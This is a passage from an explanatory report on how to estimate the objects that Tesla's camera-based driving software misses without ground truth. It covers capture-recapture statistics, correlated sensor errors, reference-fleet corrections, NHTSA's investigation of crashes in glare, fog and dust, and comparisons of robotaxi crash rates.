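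Four former employees said that managers often started projects to fix errors after news reports or social media posts about them. One project began with a video in which sunlight reflected off a passenger's watch, blinded a camera and shut FSD down. Another followed reports of Teslas failing to stop at railway crossings. Tesla may already have had its own clips of both problems, but outsiders' reports appear to have determined when it acted.

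Screens in the Utah office showed the number of miles between driver interventions. One former employee said the figure went "up and down like the stock market", without consistent improvement. Some of that movement may have come from changes in how nervous or patient the drivers were, which affect the figure as much as changes in the software do.

### When a harmless miss becomes a harmful one

One reply is that errors that leave no trace don't matter much. If nobody braked and nothing collided, the miss did no harm, and Tesla should concentrate on the misses that do. This is partly right, because a car doesn't need to detect a person on the far side of a fence, and a benchmark that counts that person as heavily as one in the road is a poor guide to safety.

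But missing the pedestrian at the kerb was harmless because the pedestrian chose to wait, and that choice did not depend on whether the cameras had recorded them. If one missed pedestrian in 500 steps into the road, then on average 499 harmless misses occur for every dangerous one. The harmless misses have the same cause as the dangerous one and are the only warning before it happens, so a developer who counts only misses with consequences loses that warning.

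A supervising driver can also keep a miss from causing harm. If a supervised Tesla fails to detect a pedestrian stepping out in front of it, the driver may brake, producing a takeover and a useful clip. In a driverless taxi, the same miss can end in a collision.

Drivers also prevent some misses by not using the system. Reuters reported that, according to research, people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, so FSD builds up fewer miles where it is most likely to fail. Shadow mode can fill part of this gap by running the network without letting it control the car while a person drives, but a driverless taxi has to handle those streets itself.

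A fleet without drivers also loses the signal from driver takeovers. Remote staff can intervene, as they did when Tesla started its Austin service, but they watch through the same cameras. If a pedestrian is too faint to show up in the images, a remote supervisor won't see them, whereas a person in the driving seat might have seen them through the windscreen.

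## Estimating missed objects with and without ground truth

Fleet data contains only the misses that leave a trace, and it doesn't show what share of all misses those are. A developer might try to estimate the rest with the arithmetic biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake without catching them all. In principle, this method can estimate how many pedestrians two detectors both missed.

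### From marked fish to missed pedestrians

Biologists estimate animal populations by capture-recapture. To count the fish in a lake, they net some, mark and release them, then net a second batch. If one fish in ten in the second batch carries a mark, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake. According to Webster and Kemp (2012) in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count fish migrating into the Limfjord, a Danish inlet, and Lincoln devised it again in 1930 for waterfowl. They add that the method suits any search for a finite number of items by two or more searchers.

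Two detectors that process the same drive are two such searches. Suppose detector A finds a objects, detector B finds b, and m objects appear in both lists. If B is as likely to find an object that A found as any other object, then m / a equals b / N, where N is the unknown total. Therefore:

N = a × b / m

For example, if A finds 80 pedestrians, B finds 60, and 48 appear in both lists, we can estimate without ground truth that there are 100 in total. The detectors found 92 different pedestrians between them, which leaves an estimated 8 that neither found.

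*From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017), a study of the formula's use in astronomy, explains that the formula holds only if the population stays the same between the two searches, the searches are independent, and every individual is equally easy to find. Two detectors that process the same moment search the same population, so they meet the first condition. But pedestrians are not equally easy to find, since some are close and in full view while others are far away or half hidden behind a van.

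### An estimate six times too low

The nuScenes count by Cao and colleagues offers a way to test the formula, because human labels show how many objects both detectors missed. Out of every 100 labelled objects, the camera detector found 46.4 (37.8 that both found and 8.6 that only it found). The lidar detector found 60.2 (37.8 and 22.4). The formula gives:

N = 46.4 × 60.2 / 37.8 = 73.9

Together the two detectors found 68.8 objects, which gives an estimate of 5.1 missed by both. According to the labels, both missed 31.2, about six times as many.

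The estimate is too low because objects that are hard for one sensor tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 50 of 100 pedestrians are close and 50 are far away. Each detector finds 90% of the close ones and 10% of the far ones, and within each group the detectors' misses are independent. Each detector then finds 50 pedestrians, and 41 appear in both lists. The formula gives a total of 61. Together the detectors found 59, so the estimated number that both missed is 2, but the true number is 41. Both lists consist mostly of close pedestrians, so they overlap heavily, which lowers the formula's estimate of the total.

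The table repeats the calculation for parts of the nuScenes data. The figures are objects missed by both detectors, out of every 100 labelled.

| Objects | Formula | Labels | Labels ÷ formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.1 | 31.2 | 6.1 |
| 0–10 m away | 2.0 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 10–30 m | 5.6 | 19.7 | 3.5 |
| 30–50 m | 6.9 | 35.2 | 5.1 |
| Over 50 m | 3.7 | 58.3 | 16 |
| Cars | 2.0 | 23.0 | 12 |
| Pedestrians | 10.0 | 37.1 | 3.7 |
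| Bicycles | 12.3 | 46.0 | 3.7 |

The detectors miss the most objects beyond 50 metres, yet the estimate of missed objects is lower there than at 10 to 50 metres. The benchmark's distance limits explain some of the gap between estimated and actual misses beyond 50 metres, but they matter much less within 10 metres, where the estimate is still 2.6 times too low.

Statisticians often deal with unequal difficulty by sorting individuals into groups and applying the formula to each group. For the invented pedestrians, this gives exactly the right answer, 50 close ones and 50 far ones. But sorting the nuScenes objects by distance hardly helps. No distance band has an estimate above 6.9, so the average over all the bands can't exceed 6.9. Objects at the same distance still differ in other ways, such as how much of them a parked car hides.

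A developer could add more groups, but would have to know what made the missing objects hard to find. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to deaths in the Gaza conflict, identifies this as the method's fundamental problem, because statisticians have to extrapolate from the patterns in the lists to people who are on none of them.

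The detectors' output alone can't reveal the mistake. For every 688 nuScenes objects that at least one detector found, both found 378, the camera detector alone found 86, and the lidar detector alone found 224. Those counts would be the same whether both detectors had missed another 51 objects or another 312.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. Cao and colleagues counted only labelled objects, but a developer without labels can't remove the false ones. If each detector also reported 5 false objects for every 100 real ones, all in different places, the estimate would rise from 5.1 to 9.9, which would be closer to the truth, but only by luck. The estimate also rises when the two detectors place the same car several metres apart, because the software counts it as two objects.

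### Two networks reading the same cameras

Cars with only cameras have no lidar detector to compare against, so the developer would have to compare two networks that read the same images. Their misses are likely to be even more dependent on each other than those of a camera detector and a lidar detector, because any flaw in the images affects both networks.

The usual measure of this dependence is the correlation between the two detectors' errors, written ρ. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the detectors always fail together. If each detector misses a share p of objects, then:

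P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The correlation between the camera and lidar detectors' misses on nuScenes works out at 0.40, and at 0.16 for objects within 10 metres.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2022), in a book chapter on whether redundancy makes automated driving easier to test, measured the correlation between pairs of neural networks that classified the same pictures of handwritten letters or everyday things such as animals and vehicles. Even when the two networks differed in training data, design and starting weights, the correlation was close to 0.6. Changing the training data reduced it most, while changing the design or starting weights made almost no difference.

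They then penalised a pair of networks during training whenever both failed together. The strongest penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy on the letters fell from more than 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked better, raising the pair's joint accuracy by almost one percentage point with a correlation of about 0.5.

The error correlation of 0.6 comes from small networks and simple pictures, so it is only a rough guide to driving software. Still, capture-recapture could fail badly at that level of correlation. If two camera networks each miss 10% of pedestrians and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both miss the same 6.4% of pedestrians. Capture-recapture would estimate 0.15%, which is more than 40 times too low.

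### A model in which the truth is unknown

Engineers at Audi and the Technical University of Munich have tried to improve on this by including the dependence between sensors in the calculation. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) summarise the method in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German conference paper on validating perception. They consider one area near the car at a time. The fleet has no record of whether the area contains an object at a given moment, only of which sensors reported one, for example the camera and radar but not the lidar.

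The model has three kinds of unknown. One is the probability that the area contains an object, p_obj. Then each sensor has a probability of detecting an object that is there and a probability of reporting one that isn't. Further unknowns describe how the sensors' errors depend on each other. The probability of seeing a pattern y is:

P(y) = p_obj × P(y if there is an object) + (1 − p_obj) × P(y if there is none)

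The engineers begin with a range of plausible values for each unknown. Bayesian estimation then gives more weight to the values that make the observed patterns likely. This produces a probability distribution for each sensor's error rates, which shows how uncertain those rates still are. Unlike capture-recapture, the model allows for false alarms.

Estimating misses without ground truth requires several sensors that cover the same area. Three sensors can produce eight patterns of detections and non-detections, whose shares add up to 100%, so the data supplies seven independent numbers. A model that assumes the sensors' errors are independent already has seven unknowns (the probability p_obj that an object is present, three detection probabilities and three false-alarm probabilities). No data is left to estimate any dependence between the errors, so engineers have to make assumptions about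 it. Five sensors supply 31 numbers for 11 unknowns, which leaves room to estimate a simple form of dependence. But several forms may fit the data equally well and still imply different miss rates.

In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information: Does One Need a Reference Truth?*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) tested a method for estimating sensors' error rates without ground truth. On synthetic data, the method recovered the known error rates as long as the model adequately described the sensors' errors and the dependence between them. They concluded that a developer could potentially learn error rates from ordinary cars with standard sensors. The main difficulty, they wrote, is checking whether the chosen model is adequate without a reference. Engineers set the dependence between errors in a simulation, but it is unknown on the road.

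Later tests used real sensors. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) compared the method's results for five overlapping sensors with ground truth from a high-resolution lidar and human labellers. The estimates had the same order of magnitude as the reference values but did not match exactly. Agreement within an order of magnitude is a loose standard for a safety figure, since the capture-recapture estimate on nuScenes was also wrong by less than a factor of ten.

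Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to Waymo's public recordings in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*. Their software first converted each sensor's list of objects into a map of occupied and empty areas. Some estimates came close to the true error rates, but the results were not robust to changes in the parameters. The researchers could use ground truth to see which settings worked, but a developer with only fleet data would have no way to choose between the different estimates.

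The method is least suited to a camera-only car. Cameras with overlapping views depend on the same light, so the model would have to correctly describe a very strong dependence between them. The method could still be useful for comparing sensors on cars that carry several kinds, or for flagging a sensor whose error rate suddenly changes.

### How much labelled data a safety claim needs

A developer who can't estimate how many objects were missed could instead label the data and count the misses. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much labelling it would take to prove directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver.

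German drivers covered about 250 million kilometres for each road death in 2019. In the most favourable case, the car has to be ten times as safe as a person, perception may account for half of the remaining deaths, and the developer labels one frame every 10 metres. The car must also drive three times the average distance per perception-related death at that target rate, without any deaths. A car that only just missed the target would have a 5% chance of passing this test by luck. These figures give 15 billion kilometres, or 1.5 trillion labelled frames. At five minutes a frame and the German minimum wage, the labelling would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's annual economic output. The least favourable case needs about 15,000 times as many frames.

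Redundancy appears to reduce the number of frames a developer needs. If two subsystems fail independently and the car is in danger only when both fail, each can be allowed to fail far more often than the whole system. The developer then needs only about 52 million frames, costing around €40 million.

Even a weak correlation removes most of that saving. When failures are rare, the probability of a joint miss is approximately p² + ρp, where p is each subsystem's failure probability and ρ is the correlation between their failures. The second term is larger whenever ρ is greater than p. In the favourable case, each subsystem may fail about 14 times per million kilometres, so a correlation of 0.01 makes the second term about 700 times the first. The developer would then need 37 billion frames, which would cost about €29 billion to label.

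Proving that the correlation between the sensors' failures is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so redundancy reduces the labelling only if the developer has other good evidence that the failures are independent.

*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar result for test driving. Its target is fewer than one serious perception error in 10 million hours. Showing with 95% probability that a single sensor meets this target would require 19.2 million hours of driving without an error. With three sensors and a majority vote, 40 hours would be enough if the sensors' errors were independent, but up to 5,900 hours would be needed if the errors had a correlation of 0.0001, and 19.2 million if they were completely dependent.

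The correlation of 0.40 on nuScenes is thousands of times higher than 0.0001. The comparison is rough, because the nuScenes figure includes every object missed in a single frame, while a dangerous error usually lasts for several. But it casts doubt on the expectation in the 2018 paper that errors should be only weakly dependent between sensors that work on different physical principles.

Tesla's customers drive 29 million miles a day with FSD. At an average of 40 miles an hour, they would reach 19.2 million hours in less than four weeks. The hard part is knowing when an error occurred.

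### Correcting a large fleet with a small one

Engineers can use a small fleet of reference cars to measure the share of missed objects that leave a trace. Gottschalk and colleagues mention a related idea, in which a strong network labels most of the recordings and engineers compare its disagreements to real errors on a smaller set with ground truth.

Suppose reference cars drive with the same cameras and software as customers' cars, and their lidar and labellers reveal 400 real misses. On the same drives, engineers run the triggers that customers' cars use, such as takeovers and hard braking, without giving them any lidar data. The triggers catch 60 of the 400 misses, or 15%. If customers' cars log 1,200 confirmed misses over the same period, the estimated number that occurred is:

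1,200 / 0.15 = 8,000

About 6,800 misses therefore set off no trigger. This is the capture-recapture formula again, with a = 400, b = 1,200 and m = 60. The estimate is more trustworthy here than with two camera networks, because lidar can reveal a miss even if nobody braked and the pedestrian is invisible in the video. It still requires misses on the reference cars to be as likely to set off a trigger as misses on customers' cars. Engineers can influence this by choosing where, when and how the reference cars drive.

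The estimate's precision is limited because the reference cars had only 400 misses. Allowing only for sampling error, the true share of misses caught by triggers could plausibly be between 11.5% and 18.5%, which gives between 6,500 and 10,400 misses. Ten times as many customer miles would barely narrow that range. With 1,600 reference misses and the same share caught, it would narrow to between 7,200 and 9,100.

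If the software makes one serious miss every 10,000 miles, collecting 400 reference misses takes 4 million miles of driving. Fifty cars that each drive 200 miles a day would need 400 days to cover that distance. Engineers would have to measure the share again for each new software version.

Two differences between the fleets can distort the share even on identical roads. First, reference cars usually have trained test drivers, who may intervene more readily than customers. If this raises the share from 15% to 25%, the estimate drops from 8,000 to 4,800. Second, reviewers of customer clips have only the video. If they could confirm only 40 of the 60 triggered misses without lidar, the correct share would be 10% and the estimate 12,000.

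Engineers can check the result against the reference cars' miss rate. If customers drove 80 million miles in the period, a rate of one miss every 10,000 miles also gives 8,000 misses. A large gap between the two figures would show that the reference cars' driving differs from customers' driving.

### Reference cars in the wrong places

The correction fails if reference cars drive mostly in good weather, because drivers catch fewer of the cameras' misses in darkness and rain. In the following invented example, triggers catch 15% of misses in clear daylight and 5% at night or in rain.

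| Conditions | Misses logged by customers' cars | Share caught by triggers | Misses that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 900 | 15% | 6,000 |
| Night or rain | 300 | 5% | 6,000 |
| Total | 1,200 | 10% | 12,000 |

If the reference cars drove only in clear daylight, engineers would divide all 1,200 misses by 15% and get 8,000, which is a third too low. Comparing this with the estimate from miles driven might not reveal the error, because cameras probably miss fewer pedestrians per mile in daylight, which would make that estimate too low as well.

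Driving in only a few cities causes the same kind of error. Drivers may watch the road more closely in city traffic than on an empty highway, and so catch a larger share of the software's misses. A share measured in central Austin would then be too high for highways, where Tesla's customers drive most of their FSD miles. The software may also make fewer mistakes in cities where the developer has collected a lot of training data.

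Berk and colleagues recommended in 2017 dividing test driving in proportion to how common each kind of weather is. In their example region, it snows 5% of the time, so 960,000 of the 19.2 million hours would have to be in snow. They noted that these proportions vary by region, so a test that represents one region doesn't represent another.

Engineers can also measure a separate share for each condition and apply it to the misses that customers log in that condition. In the table, this gives the correct total of 12,000. But the method needs many reference misses in the difficult conditions, where triggers catch the fewest. With 400 reference misses at night or in rain, triggers would catch only about 20, and the plausible range for the estimate of 6,000 would be about 4,200 to 10,300.

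Some conditions may be missing from the reference data. If no reference car has driven through a dust storm, engineers have no share to apply to the misses that customers log in dust storms. Sending a reference car into a storm may not provide that share, because thick dust can blind the lidar too.

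## The US investigation of Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is investigating nine crashes in which FSD was driving a Tesla through sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It suspects that the software failed to detect that the camera images had become too poor, and so failed to warn the driver in time. To judge this, investigators need to know what the cameras missed and when, but customers' cars have no reference sensor to record it.

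### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after receiving four crash reports under its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. In one crash a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved an injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) puts the number of cars under investigation at about 2.4 million and describes the suspected defect broadly, as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility.

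The investigators later looked beyond those four reports. In December 2025 they asked Tesla for data on 22 reported incidents, and in March 2026 they asked for data on eight, as the subject lines of Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) show.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The notice opening the analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, still with one death. Investigators planned to examine six more crashes that might be related. They had narrowed the suspected defect to one part of FSD, the degradation detection system.

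The investigation leaves out ordinary rain and darkness, which are both hard for cameras. NHTSA counts visibility as reduced only if the car can't clear the problem itself, and it treats rain as clearable with wipers and darkness with headlights. Scale AI's labellers missed a rider in dark clothes on an unlit street. If FSD did the same and crashed, the investigation would probably not cover it.

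### Noticing that the cameras can't see

Degradation detection software assesses whether the cameras' view has become too poor for FSD to drive. If it finds that the view is too poor, it can alert the driver or hand back control. Tesla developed the software in mid-2021, when the company began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update.

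FSD may detect no vehicle ahead because the road is empty or because glare is hiding a lorry. Degradation detection, which is a separate task from finding objects, has to warn the driver when such a result is unreliable.

The warning also has to come early. If a driver takes two seconds to look up, understand the warning and brake, a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 60 metres in that time and needs another 64 to stop. The warning therefore has to come at least four seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the poor view or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

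Tesla also made the alert less conspicuous in 2024 by changing the colour of the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removing the chime. Without the chime, a driver looking away from the screen may not notice the message. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how the changes affect safety.

### Labelling a view as too poor

Developers typically train and test such a detector on images that people have labelled as good enough or too poor. These labels are a separate ground truth, and they are harder to produce than boxes around cars.

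A person can tell that an image is foggy but not whether the fog is too thick, because that depends on the driving network and the car's speed. Suppose that in a certain fog the network first detects a stopped car at 60 metres. At 30 metres a second the Tesla needs about 80 metres to stop, so the fog is too thick. At 15 metres a second it needs about 24 metres, so the same fog is acceptable. To label the image correctly, Tesla has to know how far away the network can detect objects in that fog, which requires an independent record of what was there. A reference car's lidar can provide this record in glare, but radar works better in thick fog or dust.

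Labels made from the video alone overstate the share of poor views that a detector catches. Suppose the view is too poor in 1,000 recordings, but labellers recognise this only in the 700 that look hazy or washed out. The detector gives a warning in 630 of those and in 60 of the other 300. Measured against the labels, it caught 90% of the poor views, but it actually caught 69%, and its 60 correct warnings in the other recordings are counted as false alarms.

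In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests, NHTSA asked Tesla about the data used to develop two of its detectors, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asked how many examples Tesla used for training, validation and testing, how many of them show fog, glare or airborne dust, and when Tesla added more. It also asked for ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers a warning. If Tesla had trained a detector on thousands of foggy images but only a handful of dusty ones, that would probably explain its failures in dust.

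NHTSA also requested each detector's threshold and its counts of correct warnings, false alarms, missed warnings and cases where it correctly gave no warning. To see why it needs all four counts, suppose that 1,000 of a million short recordings show too poor a view.

| Detector | Correct warnings | Missed warnings | False alarms | Correct silences | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
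| Low threshold | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 989,010 | 98.99% |
| High threshold | 600 | 400 | 999 | 998,001 | 99.86% |
| Never warns | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 999,000 | 99.90% |

The detector that never gives a warning has the best overall accuracy. With the low threshold, 11 of every 12 warnings are false, and drivers would soon ignore the warnings. The high threshold removes 90% of the false alarms but misses four times as many poor views.

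A company that gets complaints about phantom braking has a reason to set a higher detection threshold. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections.

NHTSA comes closest to asking for ground truth when it requests the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and the accuracy of its speed measurements in each. Tesla can't work these out from customers' video alone, because it needs the true distances and speeds. If Tesla has no such figures or comparable test data, it must explain how it expects performance to change and why. NHTSA did not ask directly how Tesla decided which frames were too poor, or whether it checked them against lidar.

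### An update that may have affected three crashes

The crash that killed the pedestrian happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, although NHTSA doesn't say so.

Tesla then analysed the nine crashes and told investigators that the update may have affected three of them had it been installed. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reported this as a finding that the update "would have only affected three", which is stronger than Tesla's wording. An earlier warning can affect a crash without preventing it. Tesla can run new software on old video to see whether it gives a warning, but it can't find out whether the driver would have reacted.

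Three out of nine may also overstate the update's benefit, because Tesla started work on it after at least one of these crashes and may have designed it with that crash in mind. Even so, Tesla did not claim in its own analysis that the update would have affected the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

### Crashes that Tesla couldn't find

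Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA inferred that Tesla may have under-reported such crashes for parts of the period. It did not accuse Tesla of hiding them, although it is separately investigating delays in Tesla's crash reports.

Neither side has described these limits publicly. One possible cause is that Tesla relies on degradation detection to identify which crash records involve glare. A search of those records would then leave out crashes in which the software didn't detect the glare, which are the ones NHTSA is looking for.

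NHTSA has since changed its definition, which would help with this problem. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) covered crashes in reduced visibility, "including" conditions that the car had detected or that consumers had alleged. The 2026 version adds conditions identified in analysis after the crash. It also counts a crash only if FSD was on at some point in the 15 seconds before it, down from 30 in the 2024 version. The added wording may bring more crashes into the count, and the shorter period removes some, so totals under the two definitions aren't comparable.

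In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Electrek points out that Tesla blacks out the crash narrative and the software version in nearly all its reports, so the public file doesn't show whether a car was using FSD or the older Autopilot. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell how many of the 236 crashes belong in this investigation.

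### "Radar Saves Us"

One document Tesla gave NHTSA in response to the 2024 questions is titled "Radar Saves Us". The regulator wrote in July 2026 that the document appeared "particularly relevant" to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system in the conditions of the nine crashes. It asked for the internal messages about why Tesla wrote the document, the supporting reports and test records, and an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes.

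The document's contents are not public. Electrek thinks it "almost certainly" contains a Tesla analysis showing that radar catches situations that cameras miss. That is plausible, but the title would also suit a collection of clips in which radar had prevented a crash, or a memo by one of the engineers who tried to persuade Musk to keep radar. Either could list the crashes that radar prevented and leave out the needless braking it caused, which was Karpathy's reason for removing it. The test records could be more informative than the document if Tesla ran the same drives with and without radar and counted both missed hazards and needless braking.

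In private messages that Lambert later published, Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar did more harm than good. High-resolution radar is now available, and Waymo uses it, but Musk could still be right that the radar Tesla removed did more harm than good.

### Regressions and direct photon counting

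NHTSA asked Tesla to define "regressions", a metric that appears often in its internal performance documents. In software engineering, a regression is something an older version did correctly and a newer one gets wrong. If Tesla uses the word this way, two camera-only versions that fail equally in dust would show no regression there. Comparing the last version with radar to the first without it could reveal the problem. NHTSA has asked for any validation in reduced visibility from before or after the 2021 switch to cameras only.

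Tesla addresses glare with a technique it calls direct photon counting. According to NHTSA's closing notice for the preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla has publicly called it a breakthrough that eliminates camera degradation in glare, including on an April 2025 earnings call. Tesla presented the technique to NHTSA that July but asked the agency to keep the presentation confidential. The covering letter, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), mentions data captured in low visibility but doesn't explain how the technique works.

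The name suggests that the network receives the camera sensor's raw light readings instead of a picture processed for people to look at. Suppose the sensor measures brightness in 4,096 steps and the processed picture has only 256, so each step in the picture covers 16 on the sensor. If the sensor reading is 3,602 for a white lorry and 3,612 for the sky behind it, both become 225 in the picture, and the lorry blends into the sky. A network with the raw readings can still tell them apart if the noise is smaller than the difference. But if glare pushes both readings to the maximum, they are the same in the raw data too, so raw readings could reduce the effect of glare but not eliminate it when the sensor reaches its limit. They help less in thick dust, when little light from the lorry reaches the lens.

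Photon counting would also make labelling harder. A person who sees a white picture will mark the frame as too poor to use, even if the raw readings contain a lorry that the network can detect. Tesla would then have good reason to ignore some of these labels and warn less often in glare, but it would need an independent record of the lorry to know which white frames are usable. NHTSA has asked which cars have photon counting, whether Tesla changed its warning thresholds because of it, and whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash.

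### Tesla's answers

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to respond. A week before the deadline, it asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, saying it needed time to locate and compile the material. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. They include the requests about "Radar Saves Us", regressions, photon counting and the reduction of false alarms. The August deadline still applied to the detectors' counts and training examples. By early December, no answer from Tesla was public, and NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the case.

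Tesla's answers may stay secret, as earlier ones have. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that its first response revealed how FSD performs in reduced visibility and the company's own analysis of FSD's effectiveness. It wrote that competitors could use this to improve their cars, that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand, and that NHTSA has a long history of keeping such information private. For one follow-up answer, the public file contains only NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), which explains that no public version exists. InsideEVs reported that Tesla also marked all its answers about its robotaxis as confidential, after NHTSA asked about their safety in poor weather.

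The Washington Post sued for some of Tesla's safety records. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that software versions and crash narratives qualify as confidential, but that NHTSA had not shown that releasing data on the system's approved operating conditions would cause harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

CarPro noted that Tesla did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the March upgrade. Tesla's general defence is that FSD is a supervised system, that the manual warns about glare and poor weather, and that its published figures show fewer collisions with FSD on. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the cameras were impaired or that they had to step in. It sent Tesla 15 public statements and asked whether each one implies that the system can do more than it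 can. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and in another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post with a video that described FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

### What nine crashes can show about cameras

Nine crashes are enough to show that the failure occurs. When a Tesla hits a vehicle ahead, investigators know from the wreckage that the vehicle was there, so they don't need lidar to establish that FSD missed it. They can use the video and the alert log to work out how late the warning came.

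Nine crashes don't show how often Tesla's cameras fail in glare, fog or dust. Tesla's customers had driven roughly 8 billion miles with FSD by March 2026, or about 900 million miles per known crash of this kind. That rate means little because nobody has published how many of those miles were in such conditions. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by car model and driving mode, but not by visibility. The count also leaves out the times when the cameras failed but the road was empty or the driver braked. Even if the count of nine were complete, the underlying risk could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the rate calculated from it.

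The crashes also can't show that FSD is worse than a person in these conditions, because low sun and fog impair drivers too. A fair comparison would need the crash rate of people driving similar cars through the same glare.

NHTSA hasn't published the details needed to tell whether another sensor would have prevented the crashes. Ordinary radar tracks moving vehicles well and is barely affected by fog or glare, so it might have helped where FSD lost track of a moving vehicle ahead. If the vehicle was stationary, Tesla's old radar might not have distinguished it from a bridge or a sign. Lidar would have worked in the glare but perhaps not in the dust.

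The suspected defect is in the warning to the driver, so Tesla could fix it without adding a sensor. Earlier and louder alerts might be enough for a car with a driver, though on some winter afternoons FSD might hand control back to the driver every few minutes. A Cybercab has no driver to warn, so it would have to slow down or stop by itself when its view became too poor, and do so rarely enough on clear roads to be usable as a taxi.

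## What driverless service and crash rates show about the choice of sensors

A crash can be identified without a labelled scene because it leaves damage, injuries and often a police report, while a missed pedestrian may leave no trace in a car's data. If driverless cars with lidar crashed less often per mile than those with only cameras, that might seem to settle the argument over sensors without any reference cars.

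A fair comparison of crash counts, though, requires the number of miles driven, enough miles for rare crashes to show up, and a suitable group of drivers to compare with. It also requires some way to trace a difference in crash rates back to the sensors.

### Waymo's 271 million miles and Tesla's one million

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's safety data page. The total was 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*), so the fleet added about 51 million miles in the second quarter, or about 560,000 a day. On 1 September, Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, which brought its commercial driverless service to 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In California, it completed 1.53 million rides in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record,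 But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Tesla's driverless taxis run in Austin, Dallas and Houston. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that in August the Austin cars appeared to be operating with no supervisor on board. Tesla announced on 3 September that its taxis had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That increase averages roughly 14,000 miles a day, compared with about 500,000 a day for Waymo.

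The number of Teslas running without a supervisor is less clear. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reports only eight cars active in Austin in the week to 22 September, after the arrival of the Cybercab had briefly raised the number. Eight cars each driving 200 miles a day would cover 1,600 miles a day, so most of the summer's mileage must have come from a larger fleet or from other cities.

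Cybercabs had been in eight crashes by mid-November, within two months of launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). We can't calculate a crash rate without the Cybercabs' mileage. The crashes may also have been minor, because companies have to report even those that cause only modest damage. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile an hour.

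### How many miles without a death

The most serious crashes are the rarest. US roads have had 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, and deaths happen independently, the chance of driving N miles without one is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−r × N)

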